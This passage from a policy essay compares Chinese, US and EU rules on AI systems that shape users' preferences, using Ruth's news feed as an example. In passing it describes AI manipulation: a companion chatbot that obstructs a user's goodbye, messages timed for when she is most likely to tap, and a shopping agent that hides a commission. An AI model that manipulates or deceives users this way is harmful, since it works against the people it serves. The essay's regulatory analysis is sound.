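| **Filtering:** her feed drops the local paper | A way to turn off profiling (China, and very large platforms in the EU) | AI Act, if significant harm is likely; consumer law, if a seller omits facts that would change a purchase | Her loss of interest in the council |
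| **Timing:** a politics site messages her in bed | Nothing specific to the hour; China bars companions from obstructing a goodbye | AI Act, if a manipulative technique causes serious compulsive use | Choosing the minute she is most likely to tap |
| **Early commitment:** an app asks for a quick choice, then starts a subscription | Charging without informed consent (US); pre-ticked paid extras (EU) | EU consumer law, if the design distorts an average customer's purchase | A free early choice that affects later suggestions |

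Proving harm is a bigger obstacle than proving intent in most of these cases, because the AI Act, EU consumer law and US deception law can all apply to a company that meant no harm. Most preference shaping falls in the last column, which covers accurate information, free choices and slow changes that cost the person no money.

### Should the rules be broader?

Supporters of broader rules can point to that column, and can also argue that the present rules are too demanding for people who cannot see how a system treated them. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. That figure supports stronger consumer protection in general, but it doesn't measure changed preferences. The draft Digital Fairness Act would help with proof by letting courts and regulators demand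 evidence of how a design works and affects consumers, and a company's refusal could count against it.

Before the proposal came out, industry associations complained in DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) that the proposal's direction contradicted the EU's promises to simplify regulation and become more competitive. A stronger objection is that a ban on lasting, unrequested changes in taste would also cover ordinary personalisation, such as a music app introducing someone to jazz. The Commission's guidelines explicitly allow a music service to detect people's moods and pick songs to match, provided it avoids too much depressing material, and *Recital 29* protects ordinary lawful advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum already finds the guidelines' mention of people's values and opinions highly subjective and difficult to apply. A law about preferences would make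 that difficulty central, because a court would have to decide which of Ruth's preferences to protect and what she would have wanted without the feed.

Regulators can enforce rules about particular designs without knowing anyone's true preferences. They can check, for example, whether a companion chatbot tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, or whether a shopping agent hides a commission. Such rules will always miss some designs, and companies can invent new ones faster than lawmakers can ban them. But these rules are much easier to enforce than a general right not to have one's preferences changed, and they still allow a system to recommend jazz to a listener.
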